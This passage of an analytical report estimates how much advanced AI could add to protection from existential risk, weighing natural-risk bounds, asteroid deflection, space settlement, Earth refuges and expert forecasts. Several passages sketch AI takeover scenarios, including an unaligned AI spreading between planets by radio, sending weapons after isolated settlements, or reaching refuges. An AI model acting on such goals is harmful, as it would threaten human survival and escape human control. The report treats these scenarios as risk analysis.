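Some of the lowest figures also depend on what counts as an existential catastrophe. If an asteroid killed every human, another intelligent species might evolve in our place. One calculation assumes that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since the dinosaurs died out, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no successor would appear in time is then e^(−1000/132), or 0.05%, so only one such extinction in 2,000 counts as existential. The 132 million years is based on a single case and an assumed 50% chance. By the definition used here, human extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever evolves afterwards.

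Baum thinks the usual figures may be too low because they neglect disasters that destroy civilisation but leave survivors. How much this matters depends on whether the survivors would rebuild. To use invented numbers, suppose natural disasters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collapse this century, and one collapse in ten were permanent. That would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, as much as Ord's whole total. Baum doesn't offer real numbers, but human prehistory could hardly rule these out, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. The survival calculation, applied to 10,000 years without a permanent worldwide collapse, excludes only rates above 2.3% a century.

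### Asteroid defence without advanced AI

Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none of those detected is heading for the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give Ord's estimate that the chance of an impact by one this large in the coming century is now 1 in 120,000. The long-run average in the table is 1 in 5,000, so the surveys have lowered the estimated risk about 24-fold, which is close to what we would expect from finding 95% of the asteroids and ruling out an impact by any of them. This reduction came from better knowledge of the asteroids' paths, without deflecting any of them. If astronomers had found one on a collision course, the discovery would have been the first step towards stopping it.

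NASA tested the next step in September 2022, when its DART mission crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. The spacecraft had a mass of 570 kilograms and was travelling at about 22,500 kilometres an hour, according to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun*. The collision shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. Debris flying off the asteroid roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft. In 2026, researchers reported that the impact had also changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by 0.15 seconds, the first time people had measurably altered a celestial body's path around the Sun.

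The European spacecraft Hera has since reached the site and found a stadium-sized crater (ESA, *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact*, 2026). Scientists had debated whether the collision left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or did neither. Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026) reports that the images show a crater on a flattened face. Such details matter for planning a real deflection because the push depends on how much debris an impact throws out.

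DART is better evidence for the method than for our ability to stop a very large asteroid. It changed the speed of Didymos and its moon around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a metre per second. Over ten years, that would shift them by about 4 kilometres, or perhaps a few times more once their orbital motion amplified the effect. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. Deflecting an asteroid the size of Didymos, which is about 800 metres wide, would take a much heavier impact, many impacts or a very long warning.

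NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to give longer warning of asteroid impacts by finding dark asteroids and ones hidden in the Sun's glare. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the telescope was in integration and testing in May 2026, with launch no earlier than September 2027. The launch is still on track for 2027, according to a report carried by Space Launch Now's *NEO Surveyor*. On the ground, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile found more than 2,000 new asteroids in a few nights of observing before it released its first images in June 2025. Astronomers designed it to photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years, which makes moving objects easy to pick out. Machine learning already helps with such searches, so some of this protection comes from existing AI rather than the advanced AI this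 report considers.

Supervolcanoes have no equivalent of DART. Scientists can monitor a volcano for signs of an eruption, but nobody knows how to prevent a very large one or keep its sulphur out of the stratosphere, where it would dim sunlight for months or years. Protection mostly means preparing to survive the aftermath, with stored food, the resilient foods discussed earlier, and communities that can supply themselves. Governments have done little of this on the scale a global famine would require. Advanced AI could therefore add more protection against volcanoes than against asteroids, though much of the work would be ordinary food storage and production.

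### The most that AI could add

AI can remove at most the risk that the other protections leave, which is p·(1−d) in the earlier formula. We can therefore set an upper limit on AI's benefit without knowing what AI can do.

Ord's figures already allow for asteroid surveys, so they can serve as rough estimates of this residual risk. The table also shows the total risk over a million years if the risk per century, r, stays constant. This total is 1 − (1 − r)^10,000.

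| Risk that a perfect AI would remove | Over a century | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids (Ord) | 0.0001% | 1% |
| All natural risks, without pandemics (Ord) | 0.01% | 63% |
| The same, with natural pandemics | 0.02% | 86% |
| The survival limit of 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.12% | almost 100% |

The natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7% over a century. That is well below the 5% survey estimate of the risk from AI itself mentioned earlier.

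On Ord's figures, natural risk over a million years is no longer small, so a species that wants to last that long needs protection. On the very low estimates above, the combined risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes over that period would be only about 1 in 18 million. The asteroid figure may be too optimistic over such a long period, because it relies on surveys that rule out impacts only in the near future. If people stopped looking, the chance of at least one impact by an asteroid five kilometres wide would be about 15% in a million years.

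But natural risk builds up so slowly that it gives little reason to rush advanced AI. At 1 in 10,000 a century, humanity would take about 10,000 years to accumulate a 1% risk. In that time people could improve their asteroid defences, prepare for volcanic winters or settle other planets, all of which belong in the baseline. McAleese estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year adds about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, and guesses that a year of extra safety research would remove about one percentage point of risk from AI itself. If natural risks were the only other danger, waiting would reduce total risk even if that guess were a thousand times too high.

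### What the record leaves out

The survival limits hold only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Natural hazards have changed little, but people now depend on electricity, long supply chains and the good judgement of nuclear powers. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraphs. Storms of that size come every 100 to 500 years by most estimates, and for nearly all of human history they harmed nobody. One today could disable power grids and satellites, causing trillions of dollars of damage.

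Even a small asteroid could now be dangerous if someone mistook its explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an impact prompted some kind of military reaction. Air travel could also spread a pathogen that would once have killed an isolated band of people and died out with them, leaving no trace for archaeologists. Modern medicine reduces the danger from disease, but we can't tell from the historical record which effect is larger.

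Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that the record still helps. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 using the tightest limit. Human activity would therefore account for most of the risk. A more reliable way to tell an asteroid from a missile, or a power grid that can withstand a solar storm, would remove much of the danger that modern conditions add, and neither obviously requires superintelligence.

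The historical record contains almost no evidence about the risks from new technologies. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk in that year would still have been more than four times the near-certain upper limit on natural risk. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, but the survival calculation can't be used to check either of them. The 81 years since the first nuclear weapon rule out only yearly extinction rates above about 1 in 35. There is no survival record at all for engineered pathogens more dangerous than any yet made.

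## Settlement of other planets and refuges as alternative protection

In the worked example, dispersal is assumed to remove 90% of natural risk and 30% of engineered risk. AI's marginal contribution depends heavily on the 30% figure. Whether these figures are realistic depends on which disasters would spare a second settlement, whether its people could survive without the first, and how soon anyone could build it.

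Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, describes the case for settlement in terms of "pockets" of humanity. Humanity dies out only if every pocket does, so extinction becomes much less likely if a catastrophe in one pocket doesn't necessarily cause one in the others. Gottlieb acknowledges that almost no two pockets would be independent of each other for every kind of catastrophe.

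### Living without Earth

A Martian town that imported its medicines, computer chips and spare parts would survive a catastrophe on Earth only until its stores ran out. In a comment on *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024), a reader points out that people survived on Earth for most of their history with stone tools, but that nobody could breathe on Mars without machinery at least as good as today's. The survivors would have to keep a whole industrial economy going by themselves.

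Even a small closed system is hard to run. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. The oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more from outside, where a Martian colony would have no breathable air.

The colonists would also need to have children. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* describes their ability to do so as an untested assumption behind the plans for Mars, where gravity is about 38% as strong as on Earth. If children could not develop normally there, the colony would depend on immigrants and would die out within a lifetime of losing contact with Earth.

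A settlement that isn't self-sufficient can still help humanity survive a temporary disaster. Another of Rendall's readers gives the example of colonists who outlast a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic and then return to Earth. Ten years of supplies would be enough if Earth became habitable again after five, but would only delay extinction if it never did.

### Disasters that strike everyone at once

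Settlements can also fail together, through the common-cause failures described earlier. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the work on measuring such failures.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes several ways to estimate this danger in a handbook for its risk analysts. The simplest is the beta factor model, which assumes that a share β of failures stops every component and that the rest are independent. We can apply it to n settlements that each face a probability p of catastrophe. The chance of losing everyone is then about

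βp + ((1−β)p)^n.

The first term covers a single disaster that reaches every settlement, and the second covers separate disasters that happen to destroy them all. If p is 1%, the formula gives these results.

| Share that strikes all at once (β) | Two settlements | Three settlements | Ten settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
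| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When β is zero, each extra settlement makes extinction a hundred times less likely. The second settlement only halves the risk when β is 0.5, and the next eight barely reduce it further. With two settlements, shared disasters contribute more to the risk of extinction than separate ones do once β exceeds about 1%.

For small risks, dispersal removes roughly 1 − β of the risk. The worked example has dispersal removing 90% of natural risk and 30% of engineered risk, which implies a β of about 0.1 for natural risk and about 0.7 for engineered risk. AI's contribution against engineered risk increases with the β for that risk. It is about 4.5 percentage points at 0.7, but would be 1.9 at 0.3.

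The model assumes that all the settlements are equally safe, but a young colony on Mars would probably be much more fragile than Earth. If Earth had a 1% chance of being lost in a century and the colony had a 30% chance, the chance of losing both would be 0.3% even with no shared disasters, compared with 0.01% if each had a 1% chance. On the other hand, survivors might resettle a lost planet before the next disaster. If resettling took ten years, the 0.01% would fall to about 0.002%.

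Nuclear reactors provide some evidence that separation reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. The NRC counted 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021 and found, in a preliminary review, that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Components with different designs can also fail together. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, a packing fault disabled both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Settlements that bought their life support from the same company could likewise share a flaw, even if they were millions of kilometres apart.

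The comparison with pumps probably overstates how much protection dispersal gives, because it leaves out deliberate attacks. A person or an AI that wanted to kill everyone would seek out every settlement and refuge, and β for such an attack depends on the attacker's reach and determination as well as on distance.

### Which dangers cross between planets

Rendall quotes Toby Ord's view that disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are correlated across planets, so if one of them strikes one planet, it becomes "somewhat more likely" to strike others. Ord considers the correlation almost complete for unaligned AI and for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Gottlieb concludes that settlement removes only the uncorrelated part of the total risk.

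Ord's remarks give the last two rows of this table their values for Earth and Mars. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Danger | β for Earth and Mars | β for settlements around different stars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or supervolcano | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Natural pandemic | Low | Near 0 |
| Nuclear war | Depends on whether the war spreads | Low |
| Engineered pandemic | Middling to high | Low to middling |
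| Lasting tyranny | Middling to high | Lower |
| Nearby stellar explosion | Near 1 | Falls with distance |
| Unaligned AI | Near 1 | Disputed |
| Vacuum collapse | Near 1 | Near 1 |

A settlement on Mars would protect better against natural pandemics than engineered ones. The Mariner 7 probe took 128 days to reach Mars, and a crewed voyage of similar length would work as a quarantine because most infections would cause symptoms on the way. But someone could design a pathogen that caused no symptoms for a year, or carry a sealed sample to the settlement.

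Settling Mars might protect humanity less against tyranny than against disease. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires, that a government can hold together if its messages take no more than about three months to arrive. A radio signal reaches Mars in minutes but would take 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. By this estimate, one regime could rule every settlement in the Solar System, so spreading out within it would not guarantee protection against a permanent dictatorship.

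### Thorstad's doubt and Rendall's reply

Thorstad asks whether settling space could end the dangerous period described by the "Time of Perils" hypothesis. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports that Thorstad thinks it would reduce some risks but probably not the most worrying ones, such as bioterrorism and misaligned AI. By Ord's estimates, total existential risk for the coming century is 1 in 6, and removing every natural risk would lower that total by less than a thousandth of its size.

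Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine able to take control of all life on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but Thorstad expects that establishing them would take many millennia. If humanity faced a 20% risk every century, it would have about an 11% chance of lasting even one millennium.

Rendall replies that some settlements would probably survive because they had cut themselves off. An unaligned AI that spreads by radio can reach a settlement only if someone there receives the signal. People who left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, might refuse all contact and work hard to enforce that rule. Some would fail, since even twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign broadcasts, but with enough settlements only a few would have to succeed.

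The beta factor model can't represent this argument, because it has no disasters that destroy most settlements and spare one. A fuller model in the NRC's handbook adds a second number, γ. For three settlements, β becomes the share of catastrophes that reach at least one other settlement, and γ is the share of those that reach all three. The chance of losing everyone is

((1−β)p)³ + (3/2)·(1−β)·β·(1−γ)·p² + βγp.

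If p is 1% and β is 0.5, the result is 0.5% when γ is 1, as in the simpler model. If half of the shared catastrophes miss one settlement, γ is 0.5 and the result falls to about 0.25%. One isolated settlement could therefore provide more protection than several well-connected ones.

Of the several objections Rendall's readers raised, the strongest concerns motive. An AI doesn't need a receiver, because it could send an automated weapon, and a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answers that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. But the same reasoning applies to the Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Indian Ocean and refuse contact with outsiders. If the AI has no reason to kill isolated people, some would survive on Earth as well. If it wants all available matter, it has a reason to go to Pluto. The settlement adds little protection in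 either case.

That objection is strongest when the threat is an AI with goals of its own. Isolation seems more useful against a war between governments or a terrorist's virus, because human attackers have limited resources and usually a particular enemy. Rendall also suggests that some settlements might last by giving up modern technology, but this could work only on a planet where people can breathe the air.

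Readers of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad had set aside another possible end to the dangerous period, an aligned AI that permanently lowers every other risk. One reply used Thorstad's own model to show that permanently halving a 20% risk per century would extend humanity's expected future from four centuries to nine, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one. An astronomical gain would require a much lower lasting risk, whether AI or settlement provided it.

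### New dangers from settlement

Some critics think settlement would make humanity less safe. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Gottlieb quotes, lists six ways expansion through the Solar System could do this: create new causes and weapons of war, worsen natural threats, weaken restraints on dangerous technology, make totalitarian rule easier, produce descendants too different from one another to live in peace, and bring unforeseen dangers. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that humanity would split into many species and cultures that would be too far apart for any common government, constantly afraid of one another, and often at war.

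Ćirković (2019) replies to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that war between stars would rarely be worthwhile. An attacking fleet would need a very long time to arrive, the defenders could destroy whatever it had come to take, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. He adds that if diversity leads to war, it should do so sooner on Earth, where new kinds of people would live within easy reach of their enemies.

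Most of this reply concerns travel between stars, where distance favours the defender. Deudney is mainly concerned with the Solar System, where the first settlements would be. Ćirković calls it naive to expect a Mars colony to lead to deadly conflict, but gives less argument for that. Part of the reply also strengthens Ord's point about correlation. Ćirković expects violent ideologies to spread by radio and self-copying software instead of by conquest, because this would take far fewer resources. People might develop better resistance, as Ćirković expects, but a channel that can carry a harmful ideology could also carry a harmful AI.

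It is uncertain whether weapons fired across the Solar System would work. Deudney warns of giant lasers whose beams could cross the inner Solar System about as quickly as a missile now crosses the Earth. One of Rendall's readers cites an estimate that lasers would work only up to about one light-second away against a target that can react. The Moon is slightly further than that from Earth, and Mars is never closer than about 180 light-seconds.

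Asteroids are the clearer case. Deudney points out that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Gottlieb replies that bases around the Solar System would also make it easier to deflect natural asteroids, so we must weigh the two effects. But surveys have reduced the chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid to about 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, so better deflection can reduce the risk by no more than that. If settlement raised the chance of a deliberate impact of the same size by more than 1 in 120,000, it would do more harm than good on this count.

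Each new settlement also adds a place where somebody could create a weapon that threatens all settlements. Suppose each settlement had a 0.1% chance per century of doing so. With 100 settlements, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.5% per century. This calculation follows an objection from another of Rendall's readers, and it assumes that such weapons are possible and that distant settlements have no defence against them. If both are true, adding settlements increases the shared risk, which is fixed in the model.

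### When a Martian colony could count

Gottlieb, citing a 2019 study by Cannon and Britt, treats a century as the minimum time needed to build a Mars colony that could feed a million people. Such a colony would need more than food. A smaller colony might feed itself sooner, but it would have fewer people to make everything else.

Elon Musk's company SpaceX has the best-known settlement plans. In February 2026 Musk wrote that it had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). Schneid (2026) reported that Musk still described securing the future of civilisation as the overriding priority.

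These dates have slipped before. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* reports that in 2016 Musk suggested a landing on Mars by 2018. A later plan was to send five uncrewed ships in 2026 and people in 2028. *Musk Embraces the Moon* reports that by February 2026 the first departures were about five to seven years away, further off than the first landing had seemed in 2016.

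SpaceX's very large rocket, Starship, has reached orbit, but Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that it still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can carry out the planned missions to the Moon and Mars, including refuelling in space, which SpaceX has repeatedly postponed. Reusable rockets have made launches much cheaper. Gottlieb puts the price per kilogram at $54,500 for NASA's space shuttle and roughly a twentieth of that for SpaceX's Falcon 9, with a target of $10 for Starship.

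A city on the Moon might be built sooner but would protect humanity less. The journey takes about three days, which is too short to work as a quarantine, and lunar soil contains very little of the carbon and nitrogen that crops need. The city would be most useful against disasters confined to Earth's surface, and only for as long as it could survive without supplies from Earth.

Until a self-sufficient settlement exists, dispersal removes almost none of the risk, and AI's contribution in the worked example stays at 6.4 points. If a colony opened halfway through the century and immediately removed 30% of the engineered risk, AI's contribution over the whole century would fall to about 5.4 points, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time. If the chance of that happening were only one in ten, the expected contribution would be 6.3 points. Dispersal could matter a great deal over the next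 few centuries, but it gives a government little reason to discount what AI might add in this one.

### AI as a means of reaching other planets

When the colony is established may depend on AI. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, expects AI to be a key tool for the breakthroughs that settlement requires. Machines could also do much of the building. Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*, describes a plan to send robots ahead to prepare the infrastructure, and quotes a founding member of the SpaceX team who expects them to finish the settlement before people arrive.

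A baseline without advanced AI should therefore include a later colony. If a Mars colony becomes self-sufficient after 50 years with advanced AI but 150 years without it, the protection it provides in the second half of this century counts toward AI's contribution. In the worked example, this raises AI's contribution only from 6.4 points to about 6.6, because AI has already removed most of the risk that the colony would address.

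The credit would be smaller still if existing AI were enough. Robots that dig, weld and repair greenhouses don't need to be superintelligent.

Garrett also disagrees with Ord about the risk from AI itself. Garrett thinks people on several planets could try different approaches to AI, and if one planet lost control of it, the others could survive and learn from the failure. This would work only if the catastrophe stayed on one planet, which Ord thinks is unlikely.

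Even if Garrett is right about that, the colonies would come too late to spread the risk unless governments delayed superintelligence for a very long time. Garrett expects that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or centuries. Garrett suggests that, because of this mismatch, other civilisations might typically destroy themselves 100 to 200 years after becoming detectable, which would help explain why astronomers have found no signs of them. As with the Great Filter argument discussed earlier, the lack of signs is only weak evidence for this.

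### Refuges on Earth

People could build refuges on Earth much sooner than they could settle other planets. Ćirković accepts that large refuges, food stores, and banks of data and DNA could help humanity survive longer through both natural and human-caused disasters. But he argues that many of these measures would work more efficiently in space, and that humanity remains fragile while it depends on a single biosphere.

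The claim about efficiency is doubtful for anything heavy. A person eats roughly a quarter of a tonne of dry food a year. Lifting that into orbit would have cost about $13.6 million on the shuttle, and would cost $2,500 at Starship's target price. A lorry can take it to a shelter for a few dollars. The argument about a single biosphere is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the disaster and the kind of refuge.

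| Refuge | Most useful against | Main weakness | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote island | Pandemics | Dependence on imports | Low, since people already live there |
| Underground shelter | Blast and fallout | Disasters that outlast its stores | Rises with every month of supplies |
| Submarine or seabed habitat | Pandemics and fallout | Small crews and limited food | Billions of dollars for a new nuclear submarine |

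Islands have the best record as refuges. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa quarantined arriving ships and had no deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. New Zealand kept most of its population free of Covid-19 for long periods in 2020 and 2021 by closing its border. These successes required governments to act before the disease arrived, which might be impossible if an engineered pathogen spread undetected.

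An island can also feed a large population for a long time. New Zealand exports most of the food it produces, and the surrounding ocean would make a nuclear winter less cold there. But the country's only oil refinery closed in 2022, and it now imports all its refined fuel. Stocks of fuel, medicines and spare parts, or farms that could work without them, would make New Zealand a much better refuge and cost far less than a new settlement.

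Underground shelters can protect many people for a short time. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population of about nine million, but most are meant for stays of days or weeks. These shelters could save millions of lives in a nuclear war, but they would do little to prevent extinction. Preventing extinction would require some people to survive years of failed harvests. A smaller shelter with several years of food could keep people alive that long if they were inside when the disaster began or could get there safely.

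A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water and can avoid contact with the surface. An American missile submarine carries about 150 people and usually returns to port after two or three months, largely because food runs low. Navies have already paid for these vessels, so adding supplies and a plan for survival would cost far less than building new ones. But in a nuclear war the submarines would be targets, and a crew chosen to launch missiles might lack the skills to restart farming.

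One of Rendall's readers doubts that bunkers and similar defences would last as well as space settlements over a century or more. The residents of a settlement, like those of an inhabited island, need to keep it working every day, whereas a bunker or other standby refuge may sit empty for decades until a government stops paying for it.

None of these refuges would offer much protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could reach them more easily than it could reach Mars. Against other engineered risks, their main advantage is that they could open sooner than a Martian colony. If refuges removed 20% of the engineered risk from now on, AI's contribution over the century would fall from 6.4 points to about 5.1. A Martian colony that removed 30% of the risk but opened only after 80 years would lower it to about 6.0. To match the refuges, the colony would have to open within about 33 years.

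## Expert estimates of engineered risks with and without AI

The worked example uses 8% a century for engineered risk. There is no record of such extinctions, so that number has to come from forecasters, whose judgements are very hard to check. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and that it is hard to find nearer events that would indicate who is right about distant ones. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Mandel (2023) observes in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that nothing similar enough to extinction caused by AI has happened, so both sides of the debate argue from loose analogies.

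### Ord's estimates by cause

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. McAleese combines the three by assuming that they are independent:

1 − (29/30)·(29/30)·(49/50) ≈ 8.4%.

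Adding nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, each estimated at 1 in 1,000, raises the total risk only to 8.7%. This total excludes unaligned AI, which is estimated at 1 in 10.

Unforeseen dangers make up nearly two-fifths of the 8.4%, more than the quarter assumed in the earlier illustration of what advanced AI could add. This larger share helps the case for a general protector, but the estimate for unforeseen dangers also has the least evidence behind it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers are not completely objective and are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the combined risk could be from about 3% to 24%.

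Ord returned to the figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, and said none had moved far. He said nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace. Climate risk had fallen. The news on pandemics was mixed. Covid-19 vaccines had arrived within a year, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models were making it easier for more people to learn how to create pathogens.

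The talk also separates two reasons why a risk estimate can fall. Countries cut their expected carbon emissions, which made the world safer. Scientists also narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which lowered the estimate without changing the climate. AI could lower estimates in either way. If AI proved that a feared weapon could never work, forecasts would drop just as they would if it had stopped a real weapon, but it would have protected people only by stopping the real one.

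### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's figures are one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It published the results in 2023. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The participants made forecasts, worked on them in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

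Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who did so most accurately, a method called reciprocal scoring. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, lists the superforecasters' medians alongside Ord's estimates. The table adds the experts' medians.

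| Cause | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts on that risk, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Ord's numbers should be somewhat higher than the others, since an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. The experts' 1% for engineered pathogens has very little behind it. The organisers kept this question out of the team discussions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, and only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, as reported by Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

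The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1%, but their answers to separate questions about individual causes add up to less than half of that. They may have left room for unforeseen dangers or not checked that their answers were consistent, and medians need not add up in any case. The gap greatly affects the estimate of engineered risk without AI, which is about 0.08% if we add the named causes but about 0.6% if we subtract AI and natural risks from the total.

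Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about which engineered risk is worst. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, partly because there is no known scientific pathway by which a war with present arsenals would cause extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. How much AI would protect humanity therefore depends heavily on whether it can help stop an unfamiliar disease if Ord is right, and more on whether it can help governments keep the peace if the superforecasters are.

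Participants barely changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

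In discussing AI, the sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. The worried participants listed many ways it could happen, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

### Estimates of AI's own risk

Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures than the superforecasters did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as in the 2022 survey mentioned earlier, and a mean of 16.2%. In the paper's own survey, the audience of an event at Harvard answered a similar question with a mean estimate of 50.5%, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are not a representative sample.

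Prominent individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates including 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, while other experts put the risk near zero. Many of these estimates give no date, and they differ in whether they refer to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

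Most of these figures, like Ord's 10%, allow for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

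These answers are somewhat ambiguous because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. If respondents took it to mean extinction from any cause, 1% and 6% are the same as the tournament's overall medians, and AGI would seem to make no difference to total risk. If they took it to mean extinction caused by AI, the answers suggest that AGI makes that far more likely, and we learn nothing about the other dangers.

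### What the forecasts already include

Williams says a limitation of the tournament was that participants had to guess which protective policies governments would adopt. Many participants lowered their forecasts for natural disease because they expected better medicine. Most teams expected technology to make attacks with engineered pathogens easier.

Forecasters' risk estimates have also allowed for future AI, probably more each year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, most likely around 2050. Someone who believes this and estimates the risk of a pandemic by 2100 is mostly estimating the risk in a world with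 AGI.

Applying AI's 80% reduction to such a forecast can therefore count AI's protection twice. Suppose a forecaster expects a 60% chance that advanced AI will protect humanity for half the century, removing 80% of engineered risk during that time. The forecast already includes a 24% reduction (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). A forecast of 8% then implies a risk of about 10.5% without AI, and a whole century of AI protection would remove 8.4 percentage points instead of 6.4. But if the forecaster expects a 60% chance that AI will double engineered risk during that half-century, the same 8% forecast implies a risk of about 6.2% without AI, and AI's contribution to protection is negative.

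### The forecasts that would measure AI's contribution

To find AI's counterfactual contribution, we would need to ask the same people for two conditional forecasts:

1. Suppose a lasting international agreement prevents anyone from building AI more capable than the systems of late 2026. What is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, other than one caused by an AI system acting against human wishes?
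2. Suppose instead that AI far more capable than any human expert becomes available in 2040 and stays under human control. What is the chance of the same outcome?

Both questions would have to rest on the same assumptions about other protections, for example that asteroid surveys continue, suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, and no settlement beyond Earth can support itself before 2100. AI's marginal contribution is the first answer minus the second. Asking both again, but assuming a self-sufficient Martian colony from 2060, would show how much of that contribution the colony replaces.

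If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the resulting catastrophe has to count in both forecasts. Otherwise AI would appear to reduce engineered risk whenever it made weapons easier to build, because the deaths would be counted in a different category. The agreement in the first question also matters, because a forecaster told only that nobody built advanced AI might infer that a war had destroyed the chip factories, and would then give a high risk because of the war rather than the lack of AI.

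### Forecasts that come close

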